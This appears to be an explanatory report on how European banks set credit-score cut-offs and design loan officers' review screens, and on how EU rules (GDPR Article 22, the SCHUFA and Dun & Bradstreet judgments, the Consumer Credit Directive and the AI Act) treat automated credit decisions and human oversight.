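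The new scores may well be more accurate. If so, lowering both cut-offs by 12 points would restore the old caseload, but the bank would again approve people who are riskier than it meant to accept. To avoid this, it has to find more officers, narrow the band for a good reason, or accept shorter reviews or longer waits.

Even if the number of referrals stays the same, a new score can change which applicants are referred. *Credit Scores* (2024), a study of American borrowers, compared a conventional credit score with a machine-learning model. Borrowers whom the conventional score classed as "subprime" had an average default rate of 44%, but the rate was 17% among those whom the model placed in the better "near prime" class. A lender that switched models would refuse or refer different people, and its officers would have to relearn what a doubtful case looks like.

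The monitoring that supervisors expect should detect a faulty recalibration, but a correct one could pass every check and still increase the officers' work by 40%.

### Who sets the cut-offs?

In the German banks that Züger and colleagues studied, management makes the rules and IT staff put them into the system. Managers respond to outside conditions such as ECB interest rates, the law and the shortage of skilled workers. That shortage gives them a reason to keep the yellow band narrow, regardless of which width would be most profitable.

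The EBA's guidelines treat cut-offs as part of a wider division of authority. According to the text in the Open Risk Manual's *Credit Decision Making*, a bank should set out the powers and limits of each decision-maker and any automated model, in line with the risks it wants to take. *Response to consultation Paper on draft Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, a submission that the EBA published, describes banks in which the risk function helps set credit policy but has no mandate to decide individual cases.

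The draft guidelines would also have limited the number of approvals a person could give under delegated authority. Respondents objected that this would slow down service to customers, and the submission added that the number of decisions has no connection with the bank's risk. The EBA agreed that such limits might not be feasible, and the final text instead mentions limits on the duration of the authority or the size of the approvals. The objection about risk seems hasty, since it holds only if officers review the four-hundredth case as carefully as the fortieth. But a limit on approvals would have been a poor remedy anyway, because it would not have counted the time officers spend on refusals.

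### How do banks test a cut-off?

Before changing a cut-off, analysts can apply the new one to past applications and compare the results. *Credit acceptance process strategy case studies* (2014) gives an example with simulated instalment loans. A cut-off based on the PD rejected 9,325 of 23,637 applications, or 39%. The default risk was 27% among rejected applications and 3.9% among accepted ones. Accepting everyone would have lost the lender about 7.8 million zlotys, and the cut-off reduced the loss to about 0.5 million. Since the accepted loans still lost money overall, the lender would need a stricter cut-off or a higher margin, unless these customers were profitable in other ways.

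The simulation includes an outcome for every applicant, but a real bank has outcomes only for the loans it made. Those outcomes give too favourable a picture because an earlier score had already removed the applicants who looked worst.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, measured how misleading it can be to test a scorecard only on accepted loans. In their simulation, such a test predicted that about 1% of the loans the scorecard approved would go bad, but the true figure among new applicants was 21%. The simulation assumed that most applicants were bad risks, so few ordinary banks would be that far off. They also used real data from Monedo, a German online lender that had approved some loans at random. The typical error there in predicting the share of bad loans was about 3.6 percentage points, which still matters when the break-even PD is 6.25%.

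A crude remedy is to assume that everyone the bank refused would have defaulted. On the Monedo data, models trained this way predicted worse than models that ignored refused applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues had more success with a method for testing scorecards. They treated each refused applicant's existing score as a rough probability of default, drew an outcome at random from that probability, and calculated the scorecard's performance on accepted and refused applicants together. They repeated this many times and averaged the results, which reduced the error on the Monedo data from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. They estimate that a lender choosing its acceptance rate with the corrected test could raise profit by about 8%, though this depends on assumptions about small, expensive loans.

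Officers' own decisions can make the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 applicants have 575 points, and 45 of them would default. Because of what they learn in conversation, officers refuse 150 applicants, including 20 of the 45. Of the 850 who get a loan, 25 default, or 2.9%. An analyst who sees only the scores and repayments may conclude that people with 575 points are safe enough for automatic approval. Once the software approves all of them, the default rate rises to 4.5%, because officers are no longer there to refuse the other 20.

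The most direct remedy is to approve a few applicants below the cut-off at random and see whether they repay, as Monedo did. At a PD of 10%, the bank in the example would lose an average of 240 euros on each loan, or 48,000 euros on 200 of them. It would also have to leave out anyone who couldn't afford the payments, so it would fill only part of the gap in its knowledge.

### Have the cut-offs already decided?

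At a referral rate of 25%, the software decides 900 of the 1,200 applications a day. Arguably, whoever set the cut-offs has therefore already made most of the decisions, and the loan officer handles only the rest. The cut-offs also influence those remaining cases, since they determine how many minutes each one gets.

Bankers tend to disagree. A credit risk expert whom Züger and colleagues interviewed insisted that "people make the decisions" and cited analysts' overrides. That fits the yellow cases well but not the other 900. A better argument is that the rules management sets are also human decisions. The researchers' definition of a human in the loop partly supports this, because it includes people who shape a system as well as those who handle individual cases, if their influence is significant.

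A manager who sets a cut-off decides how to treat a class of applicants, without seeing the car buyer's file or knowing anything about her that the data fields omit. The reply is right that people are responsible for the automatic answers, but if she gets an automatic refusal, nobody has considered whether the rule makes sense in her case.

Managers also need to know what effect their rules have. After the vendor's recalibration, the system automatically refused 60 more applicants a day, although no manager had changed a cut-off. The bank could fairly call those refusals management's decision if someone had shown the managers the effect beforehand and they had chosen to keep the cut-offs. If they learned of it only from the officers' growing backlog, it would be hard to name anyone at the bank who had decided on the extra refusals.

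## What does the loan officer see, and does the screen affect review?

When an application falls in the referral band, a loan officer opens it on a screen designed by the bank or its software vendor. The designer decides what the officer sees first, which answer is easiest to give and how much work it takes to disagree. Researchers have tested some of these choices in lending experiments, but none of the known experiments took place in a European bank's credit department.

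### Colours, numbers and reasons

The traffic light that German bank staff see is quick to read but hides differences in risk. With cut-offs at 600 and 560 points on the textbook scale, yellow covers PDs from 2.0% to 7.4%. The car buyer, at 4.5%, gets the same colour as someone at 7%. A score would show the difference, but 575 points means little to an officer who doesn't know the scale. A PD is easier to use because the officer can compare it with the break-even PD, which was 6.25% for the car loan.

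A yellow warning flag on a model's uncertain predictions can also fail in two ways, according to *Unequal Uncertainty*. The lender may follow the model despite the flag, or may refuse someone the model rated a good risk, either out of prejudice or because the warning is off-putting.

Officers may not know what produces the colour. Züger and colleagues noticed that even staff who worked closely with the rule-based recommendation system called it AI. An officer who thinks the software has learned from thousands of similar customers may trust it more than one who knows that a single rule turned the light yellow.

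The screen can also list reason codes. For the car buyer, they were high loan instalments and a short time in her current job. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) found that loan officers use prominent figures as "red flags" to decide where to look for more soft information. The car buyer's officer would probably phone her about the new job. If the screen put her rent first, the call might be about rent. The choice of reasons can therefore influence what the officer finds out.

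Loan evaluators may also receive guidelines based on an algorithm. *Out of Balance?* (2025), which examined how such guidelines affect very small businesses, argues that lenders should preserve evaluators' professional discretion when they use algorithms.

German bank staff have complained that they have nowhere to record facts that fit no data field. A free-text field gives an adviser somewhere to write them down, but a scorecard can't use such a note, so it helps only if the officer reads it.

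### What it takes to disagree

Under the German scheme, a yellow light comes without a clear recommendation. Other systems suggest an answer even when a person decides. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that lends to small businesses. According to the study's slides, the company's AI recommends approval or rejection and proposes an amount, an interest rate and a repayment period, and the officer can change all of these. The officer sees the proposed terms even when the AI recommends rejection, which probably makes an override easier because the officer doesn't have to work out a loan from scratch.

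An on-screen control can also let lenders partly disagree with a score instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that sells credit scores to lenders and added a slider to its platform that let lenders adjust the score using their own judgment.

If the screen preselects an answer, the officer can accept it with one click. An override may require a written reason, a second signature or both. Suppose the screen preselects an answer for each of the day's 300 referred cases, officers override 30 of them, and each override takes five minutes to explain. The explanations take 150 minutes, less than half of one officer's day, and leave a record that managers can use later. But only an officer who disagrees has to spend 5 of the 18 minutes available for the case on an explanation. A hurried officer therefore has a reason to agree that has nothing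 to do with the applicant. Requiring an equally long explanation for every decision would remove this difference, but it would take 1,500 minutes a day, the working time of more than four officers.

A bank may want a second signature only when an officer approves an applicant the system recommended refusing, because a default costs the bank much more than losing a good customer. But this makes refusing the easier choice. Nobody would check an officer who turned down applicants the system had rated as good risks, which is the case *Unequal Uncertainty* considers most troubling for discrimination.

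No known experiment has isolated the effect of a preselected answer or a second signature on credit decisions. There is much more evidence about explanations.

### Does it help to show the model's reasons?

For *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. Its four versions differed in whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the advantage varied among the versions.

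Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate and that following it was usually sensible. The gains came from the relatively few cases in which evaluators corrected a mistake. Showing them the rationale did not make them disagree much more often, but it made their overrides more selective and effective.

Evaluators were especially good at spotting mistakes when the rationale seemed to contradict itself. For example, a screen might recommend refusing the car buyer but list her clean payment record and ten-year-old bank contract as the main factors, which gives the officer a specific reason to look again. When evaluators simply judged applicants differently from the algorithm, they disagreed with its recommendations more often, but this did not improve the joint decisions.

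Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse, as one would expect when the algorithm is accurate. If the system is right in 270 of 300 cases, an officer who overrides 30 at random will correct about 3 mistakes and create about 27. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides help only when more than half of them are right.

According to Lu, the evaluators improved mainly by making fewer wrongful refusals, without making significantly more risky approvals, so they had not simply become more lenient with everyone.

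### More information and explanations together

Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* describes a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, which operated in China, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025). The experiment varied how much evaluators knew about applicants and whether they saw the machine's explanation. Evaluators saw either 12 common items, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other lenders, or about 60 more. The additional items included online shopping, phone use, spending on gaming cards, and visits to places such as malls and hospitals.

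| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Evaluators, before the company introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators with about 70 items | 10.6% |
| AI alone with about 70 items | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with about 70 items and the AI's explanation | 3.1% |

Evaluators who had both the large file and the explanation had 21 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans than the AI alone, but neither was enough by itself to beat the AI. When evaluators saw only 12 items, adding an explanation lowered the default rate by 2.5 percentage points compared with evaluators working unaided, but they still did no better than the AI alone.

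According to Lu and Zhang, the combination made evaluators rethink the case and connect the factors the machine highlighted with others it had overlooked. An evaluator with only 12 items has less to check an explanation against, and one with 70 items but no explanation may not know where to start. The rethinking also reduced a gender bias that came from the AI's heavy reliance on online gaming, which is more common among men.

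These figures need some caution because a lender can lower its default rate by approving fewer people, and the business school's article doesn't give approval rates. The experiment is also not fully independent of the one by Wang, Zhang and Lu, since the two papers share two authors and both experiments vary the same two features of the screen.

Lu and Zhang suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine and using people for cases whose features form no consistent pattern. This fits poorly with a referral band, which sends borderline scores to officers. The software would have refused outright the man living on severance pay until his pension started, yet his case seems closer to the kind where Lu and Zhang expect people to help.

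### When explanations don't help

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) found less benefit from explanations. They asked 288 people, most with little lending experience, to decide on eight loan requests. Some got no AI help, some saw only the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and others also saw one of four kinds of explanation. Explanations that showed how much each data field contributed to the prediction, a fuller version of reason codes, did not significantly improve participants' accuracy.

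Counterfactual explanations show what would have changed the result, such as a smaller loan. They narrowly missed the study's strict threshold in the main test but did better in a follow-up analysis. Participants found them harder to understand than explanations by data field.

The AI's displayed confidence had a clearer effect. The odds that participants followed high-confidence advice were about 3.4 times the odds for low-confidence advice, so someone who accepted half of the low-confidence advice would accept about 77% of the high-confidence advice. Participants were more accurate when confidence was high, so relying on it was often reasonable. But the screen showed the AI's accuracy as 83%, while it was right about only 63% of the loans in the study. A bank can create the same problem by displaying a figure from the vendor's tests that doesn't hold for its own customers.

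Professionals can also follow bad advice when they see the reasons for it. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a European Commission study, recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 of them in banking. Each banker chose between two loan applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier decided how much of a small loan they would repay in a game, and the bankers earned whatever their chosen applicants paid back.

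One group of bankers decided without AI. A second received recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The recommendations showed positive and negative weights for each characteristic, so bankers could see when an applicant's gender had counted against her. Across banking and hiring, participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. In interviews afterwards, they tended to put their employer's interests before fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

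Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, got a different result in a laboratory experiment on real 10,000-dollar loans from an American lender. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants became more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. They avoided the explanations less when Chan presented them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details.

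Incentives may partly explain the difference between the two studies, since the European bankers also earned more when borrowers repaid. An officer whose bonus depends on defaults may have a similar reason not to click "show explanation". Showing the reasons automatically would remove that choice, though the European experiment suggests the officer might still follow the advice.

Chan also found that participants undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate by adding to what they already knew. A bank therefore can't judge an explanation only by how often officers open it or how much they like it.

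### Before or after the officer's own view

A bank could hide the automated rating from risk analysts until they have recorded an opinion. An analyst who receives only yellow cases would still know that the software did not clearly approve or refuse the applicant.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 participants first judged a loan applicant from 11 facts, such as income and loan amount. They then saw an AI's advice with explanations and could change their answer. Some explored the explanations on a dashboard, and others asked questions about them in a chat. Both groups relied on the AI too much, and a chat that used a large language model made this worse.

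He and colleagues suspect that fluent explanations made people feel they understood the system better than they did. If so, a more helpful-looking screen could weaken review. Their experiment shows that deciding first is not a reliable safeguard on its own, but not whether it reduced over-reliance, because everyone decided first.

Stronger measures force people to think before they can use the advice. In a 2021 experiment on making meals healthier, which He and colleagues cite, Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures reduced over-reliance. But choosing ingredients is very different from assessing a borrower, and no known experiment has tested the method with loan officers at a European bank.

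### Would a better screen work in a European bank?

A European bank would find it hard to build a file as large as the Chinese lender's. EU data protection law limits banks to the data they need, and a bank would struggle to justify collecting records of hospital visits or gaming purchases. A European loan officer can still look at account histories and phone the applicant. That might provide enough information to check an explanation, but this is untested.

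The mistakes may also be harder to find. Before the Chinese lender introduced AI, 12.8% of its loans defaulted. Applicants in the example bank's referral band have PDs of 2.0% to 7.4%, so an officer there has to look through more good borrowers to find each future defaulter.

Contradictory reasons are probably also rarer with a simple scorecard because a given fact is worth the same points for every applicant. The finding about contradictions may therefore matter most for banks that use machine-learning models.

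There is little evidence from European bankers. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, found that bankers at a large European savings bank did not lower the quality of AI investment advice when they had the final say. This suggests that bankers can have the final say over a good system without worsening its results, but investment advice involves different judgments from credit decisions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2022), which explored screens for investigating unfairness, recruited only six loan officers, five of whom had experience granting loans at Italian branches.

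A European bank could run its own trial by giving half of its officers a new screen and comparing defaults on the two groups' loans after about a year. It would have trouble counting wrongful refusals, though, and Wang, Zhang and Lu found most of the benefit there.

A new screen also takes time to use. If officers need three minutes per case to record a first view before they see the recommendation, 300 referred cases a day would take 900 minutes, the working time of two and a half officers. At 50 euros an hour, this would cost the bank 750 euros a day. A default costs 6,000 euros, so the step would pay for itself if it prevented one more default every eight working days without turning away more good customers. That seems achievable, but a bank that can't find two or three more officers would have to cut the rest of each review from 18 minutes to 15.

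## When does the law treat a decision as the loan officer's?

A good screen and enough time for each case help an officer reach a real decision, but EU law has its own tests of whether a person decided. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone, and a 2023 judgment extended this restriction to some scores that banks buy. The new Consumer Credit Directive lets customers ask for human review. The AI Act will require banks to assign trained people to oversee many scoring systems.

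### What does Article 22 prohibit?

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, although the wording suggests a right that the customer has to claim.

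A bank may still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the customer has explicitly consented. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the customer give her point of view, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

Lawyers can dispute whether an automated decision is ever "necessary" for a loan, since an officer could make the same decision more slowly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle this by allowing automated decisions under the contract exception even where a person could have made them. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the Commission's GDPR changes will probably take years to approve and introduce.

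Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. An analyst who assesses a yellow case meets this test, but an adviser who tells a customer about a red light, with effectively no discretion, does not. The law would probably treat that refusal as automated even though the customer met an employee in person. The same applies when an officer signs every file but only confirms the software's result.

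### How did a score become a decision?

In July 2018 a German consumer applied for a 5,000-euro loan from EasyCredit, a service of TeamBank. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank turned her down. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA had no negative payment entries about her.

She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the contract decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to intervene, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

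The Court considered each condition of Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will meet her payment commitments. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the GDPR's term for automated evaluation of a person. To assess the effect on the applicant, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". It concluded that the bureau's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

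The Court also found that counting only the bank's answer as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it would not have made a decision, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

SCHUFA therefore needs one of the exceptions whenever a lender draws strongly on its score. The Wiesbaden court thought that only § 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act could provide one under national law. It had serious doubts about that provision, which regulates the use of scores but not their calculation. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the provision was valid, and said that without a valid provision SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition.

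A German bill would have added a § 37a to authorise the calculation of scores, but it lapsed with the parliamentary term (Blasek, 2025). PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, written about two years after the judgment, says lawmakers are still working on the provision and expresses doubt that it will satisfy EU law.

### Why does the vendor's position depend on the bank's officers?

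Suppose 1,000 applicants a year have a bureau score below the level a bank wants. If the bank's analysts review these cases and approve 300, it would be hard to argue that the bank draws strongly on the score. If the bank instead refuses all 1,000 automatically, as some German banks do with low scores, the bureau has made an automated decision about each applicant, even though it sent the same scores.

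The same change can happen if analysts get busier and start accepting the low score as the answer, so their approvals fall from 300 to 10. The bureau then needs an exception it didn't need before, although it has changed nothing and probably doesn't know what happened.

But a refusal rate is weak evidence by itself. Analysts might examine all 1,000 cases carefully and still refuse 990, because people with low scores are often bad risks. A court would have to look at how the analysts worked to find out whether the score or the analysts determined those refusals.

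Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that a credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, which is before it can know how a lender will use the score. The article suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. It cites American law, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how lenders use the scores.

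A bank's own software can make an automated decision even when the bureau's score does not determine the result. If the software combines the score with income and existing debts and then refuses the car buyer without human involvement, Article 22 applies to the bank, though it may not apply to the bureau. When a vendor only runs a model on the bank's instructions, Article 22 probably also applies to the bank rather than the vendor, because the SCHUFA judgment concerned a bureau that processes data for its own purposes and passes the score to a separate company.

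PayTechLaw warns banks that using a SCHUFA score as a knock-out criterion may trigger Article 22. To avoid this, a bank has to show that it made an overall assessment in which the score played only a supporting role, and documented human involvement may help. If the bureau calculated the score unlawfully, the bank's use of it is not automatically unlawful, but the bank is in a worse position if it actually knows about the problem.

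### How have German courts applied the test?

Some regional courts have come close to presuming that lenders draw strongly on SCHUFA's scores. PayTechLaw reports that the Bayreuth court reasoned that lenders pay for the scores and, in automated mass business, rarely approve an applicant with a negative result. It left it to SCHUFA to prove otherwise and awarded the claimant 3,000 euros for several violations. A court in Bamberg awarded 1,000 euros and barred SCHUFA from producing the claimant's score by exclusively automated means. The Leipzig court thought an abstract risk that the score would have a determining influence was enough. SCHUFA announced appeals against all three judgments.

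Higher regional courts have asked for proof of the score's influence on the particular refusal. In *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the court in Nuremberg held that a mere possibility of influence is not enough and noted that a bureau can't see how lenders decide. Claimants can't see this either, which makes the proof hard for them to obtain.

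OLG München's *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025), from the higher regional court in Munich, sets out the stricter view in more detail. The claimant had shown that lenders and brokers turned him down, but not why. The court asked whether the person who decides still has a choice, or whether anything besides the score can influence the result. It stressed that the Court of Justice had taken the phrase "in almost all cases" from the Wiesbaden court without checking the claim. The Munich judges doubted that the claim is true even for most loans, because German law requires lenders to consider income, assets and other such matters as well as the score.

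That last argument has two weaknesses. A duty to consider income does not show that a bank lets a good income outweigh a bad score, and PayTechLaw notes that neither the Consumer Credit Directive nor the German law implementing it settles how much weight such factors must have. Also, either a person's discretion or the presence of other factors can satisfy the Munich test, although software can weigh other factors without any person exercising discretion.

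The Wiesbaden court gave its final judgment on 19 November 2025 and took a broader view than the Munich court. According to PPC Land, it found TeamBank's reliance on the score sufficient, even though the bank had argued that the score was one factor among many, alongside income checks and debts. TeamBank requested the score for every application, and the score influenced several stages of the process. SCHUFA had also built the scorecard specially for EasyCredit, using TeamBank's experience of defaults. A vendor that tailors a score to one lender's loans may therefore find it harder to argue that the score is only background information.

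The court allowed an appeal, including one directly to the Federal Administrative Court. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has heard a separate case about what SCHUFA must explain. Ad Hoc News (2026) reports that at a hearing on 18 June 2026 the judges leaned towards limiting the full right to an explanation to cases with an automated decision, and that calculating a score does not necessarily count as one. They planned to rule on 21 October 2026, and that ruling may have narrowed the right in Germany.

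### What must a lender or bureau explain?

In the leading case on explanations, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. It based the refusal on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. The information it sent suggested that she was creditworthy, so it did not explain the refusal.

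In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised a customer's right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the scoring company actually applied, in a form the customer can understand. The company must explain them even if its model is complicated. A complex formula is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had instead wanted the company to hand over the formula, the value it had assigned to the customer for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers.

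The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a customer how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose the car buyer scores 555 points and the software refuses her, because it only refers applications to an officer from 560 points. The bank could tell her that it used her existing loan instalments and her time in her current job, that the instalments counted most against her, and that an officer would have received her application if her instalments had been 100 euros a month lower. A reason code such as "high loan instalments" probably isn't enough, because she can't tell from it how the bank used the figure or how much it mattered.

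A company also cannot refuse to disclose information simply by citing trade secrets. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), national law may not set a general rule excluding trade secrets from the right of access.

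The Wiesbaden court applied these principles to the EasyCredit score. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA must identify the data it used, explain why they help predict repayment and rank them by influence, but may keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. The judges saw little reason for more secrecy after SCHUFA announced a score that consumers can calculate themselves.

Some complaints remain despite the published points table. In cases that German advice centres recorded between March and May 2026, the vzbv found that SCHUFA did not always give people who enquired a concrete explanation of the factors or their weight. The cases come only from people who sought help, so they can't show how often SCHUFA's answers fall short.

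If the bank's own software made the decision, the bank has to explain it, even if a vendor built the model. It can do so only if the vendor supplies the necessary information. But the right to an explanation applies only if an automated decision was made. In Austria, a company asked the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), the supreme administrative court, whether the right requires a specific decision or applies even if the company may have contributed to one "somehow, somewhere, sometime".

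### What have regulators punished?

Two German authorities have fined financial companies over automated refusals of credit cards. In May 2023, the Berlin data protection commissioner announced a 300,000-euro fine against a bank (BlnBDI, *Computer sagt Nein*, 2023). The Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists the bank as Deutsche Kreditbank. The bank's software had turned down a customer with a good credit history and a high income, and the customer wanted to know why.

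HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that the Hamburg commissioner fined a financial company 492,000 euros. The company's software had refused several customers despite their good credit standing, and the company did not adequately answer their requests for reasons. The commissioner reduced the fine considerably because the company worked to improve its process, and the company accepted the fine.

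In both cases the authority objected to poor explanations of decisions that software had plainly made alone. No bank is known to have been fined because its officers only appeared to review cases. Such a case would be harder to bring, because the authority would need evidence of how the officers worked, while a missing explanation is easy to prove from letters.

A decision by Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) concerns a consumer's complaint about both the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. Naming both companies makes sense when it is unclear which one made the decision. PPC Land lists a September 2025 ruling by an Austrian authority, apparently in this case, that automated credit scoring was unlawful.

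### What changed for consumer loans in November 2026?

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) has applied since 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros but not mortgages. Article 18 requires lenders to assess creditworthiness thoroughly, using information about the customer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances.

If this assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the customer can request human intervention. She can then get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her about these rights.

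Article 18 does not contain the word "solely", so the car buyer can ask for an explanation and a review under the directive even if an officer weighs the score along with her other papers before refusing her. Article 22 probably doesn't apply in that case. To use her rights under the directive, she doesn't need to show that the bank drew strongly on the score or that the software counts as AI.

But the applicant gets a human review only if she asks for it. The man living on severance pay until his pension starts could now demand that someone look beyond his empty income field, provided he reads the notice and thinks it worth the trouble. The directive also doesn't guarantee that the review will be a good one. Article 18 leaves much of the procedure to national law and the banks, so a bank could have the reviewer check only whether the software applied its rules correctly, which would hardly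 amount to a review of the decision.

These rules come from a directive, so customers rely on their own country's version of them. PayTechLaw reports that Germany's version took effect on 20 November 2026 and may also affect merchants that offer instalment payments or "buy now, pay later". Courts have had little chance so far to decide what counts as a sufficient review.

### What will the AI Act require?

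The AI Act regulates the scoring system itself. Point 5(b) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud.

A bank can't avoid the high-risk classification by having an officer make the final decision. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends only on the system's intended purpose, and human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classified as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that perform minor or preparatory tasks, but credit scoring is almost by definition profiling, and the law firm Cuatrecasas notes that systems that profile people can't use these exemptions.

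The Commission's draft also deals with several borderline cases:

- If several AI components work together to influence a decision about a person, they count as one system, so splitting a model into harmless-looking parts doesn't help.
- A model that only sets prices is not high-risk under this point, but one that also assesses creditworthiness is.
- A model that only calculates a bank's capital requirements is outside the category, unless the bank also uses it to score applicants.
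- Loans for leisure or travel do not count as essential services. A provider that wants to rely on this must show that its system serves only such purposes, and a general consumer-loan model would not qualify.

These guidelines are a draft. The consultation ran until 23 June 2026, and Management Solutions, in *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), expected the Commission to adopt a final version afterwards, but none is known. Even a final version would not bind courts, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice. It is also uncertain whether an ordinary logistic scorecard counts as AI.

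The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Systems that banks put into service before then don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission's draft would take banking law's definition of a material model change into account when judging whether a change is significant. A bank that keeps its old model could therefore remain outside these duties for years, while a competitor that introduces a better one after that date has to comply at once.

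### How do the vendor and the bank share the duty of oversight?

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough.

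Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and tell people when it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. A vendor can supply an override button, but only the bank can give officers permission and time to use it. A bank that builds its own model, as most of the banks the ECB interviewed do, has the duties of both provider and deployer.

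This division is harder to apply to bureau scores. In one of the Commission's examples, a credit agency is the deployer of the system that calculates the score, even though another company uses the result to decide on a loan. The agency would then have to assign people to oversee its system, although they never see the loan application. The bank's loan officer sees the application, but the bank may not be a deployer of the agency's system. The bank would still have its own duties if it fed the score into its own high-risk model.

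DLA Piper (2026) sees applying the Act on top of banks' existing strict rules for credit models as a key challenge, although the EBA found no conflict between them in its November 2025 comparison, mentioned earlier. The Act lets banks meet some duties, such as monitoring and record-keeping, through their existing governance. It doesn't allow this for human oversight, so a bank can't assume that its current four-eyes procedure is enough.

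### Does any of these rules limit the caseload?

None of the three sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of cases per officer.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the customer must do | Minimum time or maximum caseload |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision by software alone that significantly affects a person, including a bureau score on which the lender draws strongly | Nothing for the prohibition to apply; ask for a person where the contract or consent exception allows the decision | None |
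| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Any automated processing of personal data in the creditworthiness assessment | Ask for an explanation or a review | None |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from 2 December 2027) | A high-risk AI system for credit scoring, even if an officer decides | Nothing | None |

The missing numbers are understandable, since a simple case may need three minutes and a complicated one an hour. A lawyer could still argue from the general wording that a caseload is too high. Under the 2018 guidelines on Article 22, the officer should consider all the relevant data, which is impossible in 40 seconds per file. The "support" that Article 26 of the AI Act requires could reasonably include enough colleagues to share the work. But a court or an authority would have to set the limit, and none is known to have done so for credit decisions.

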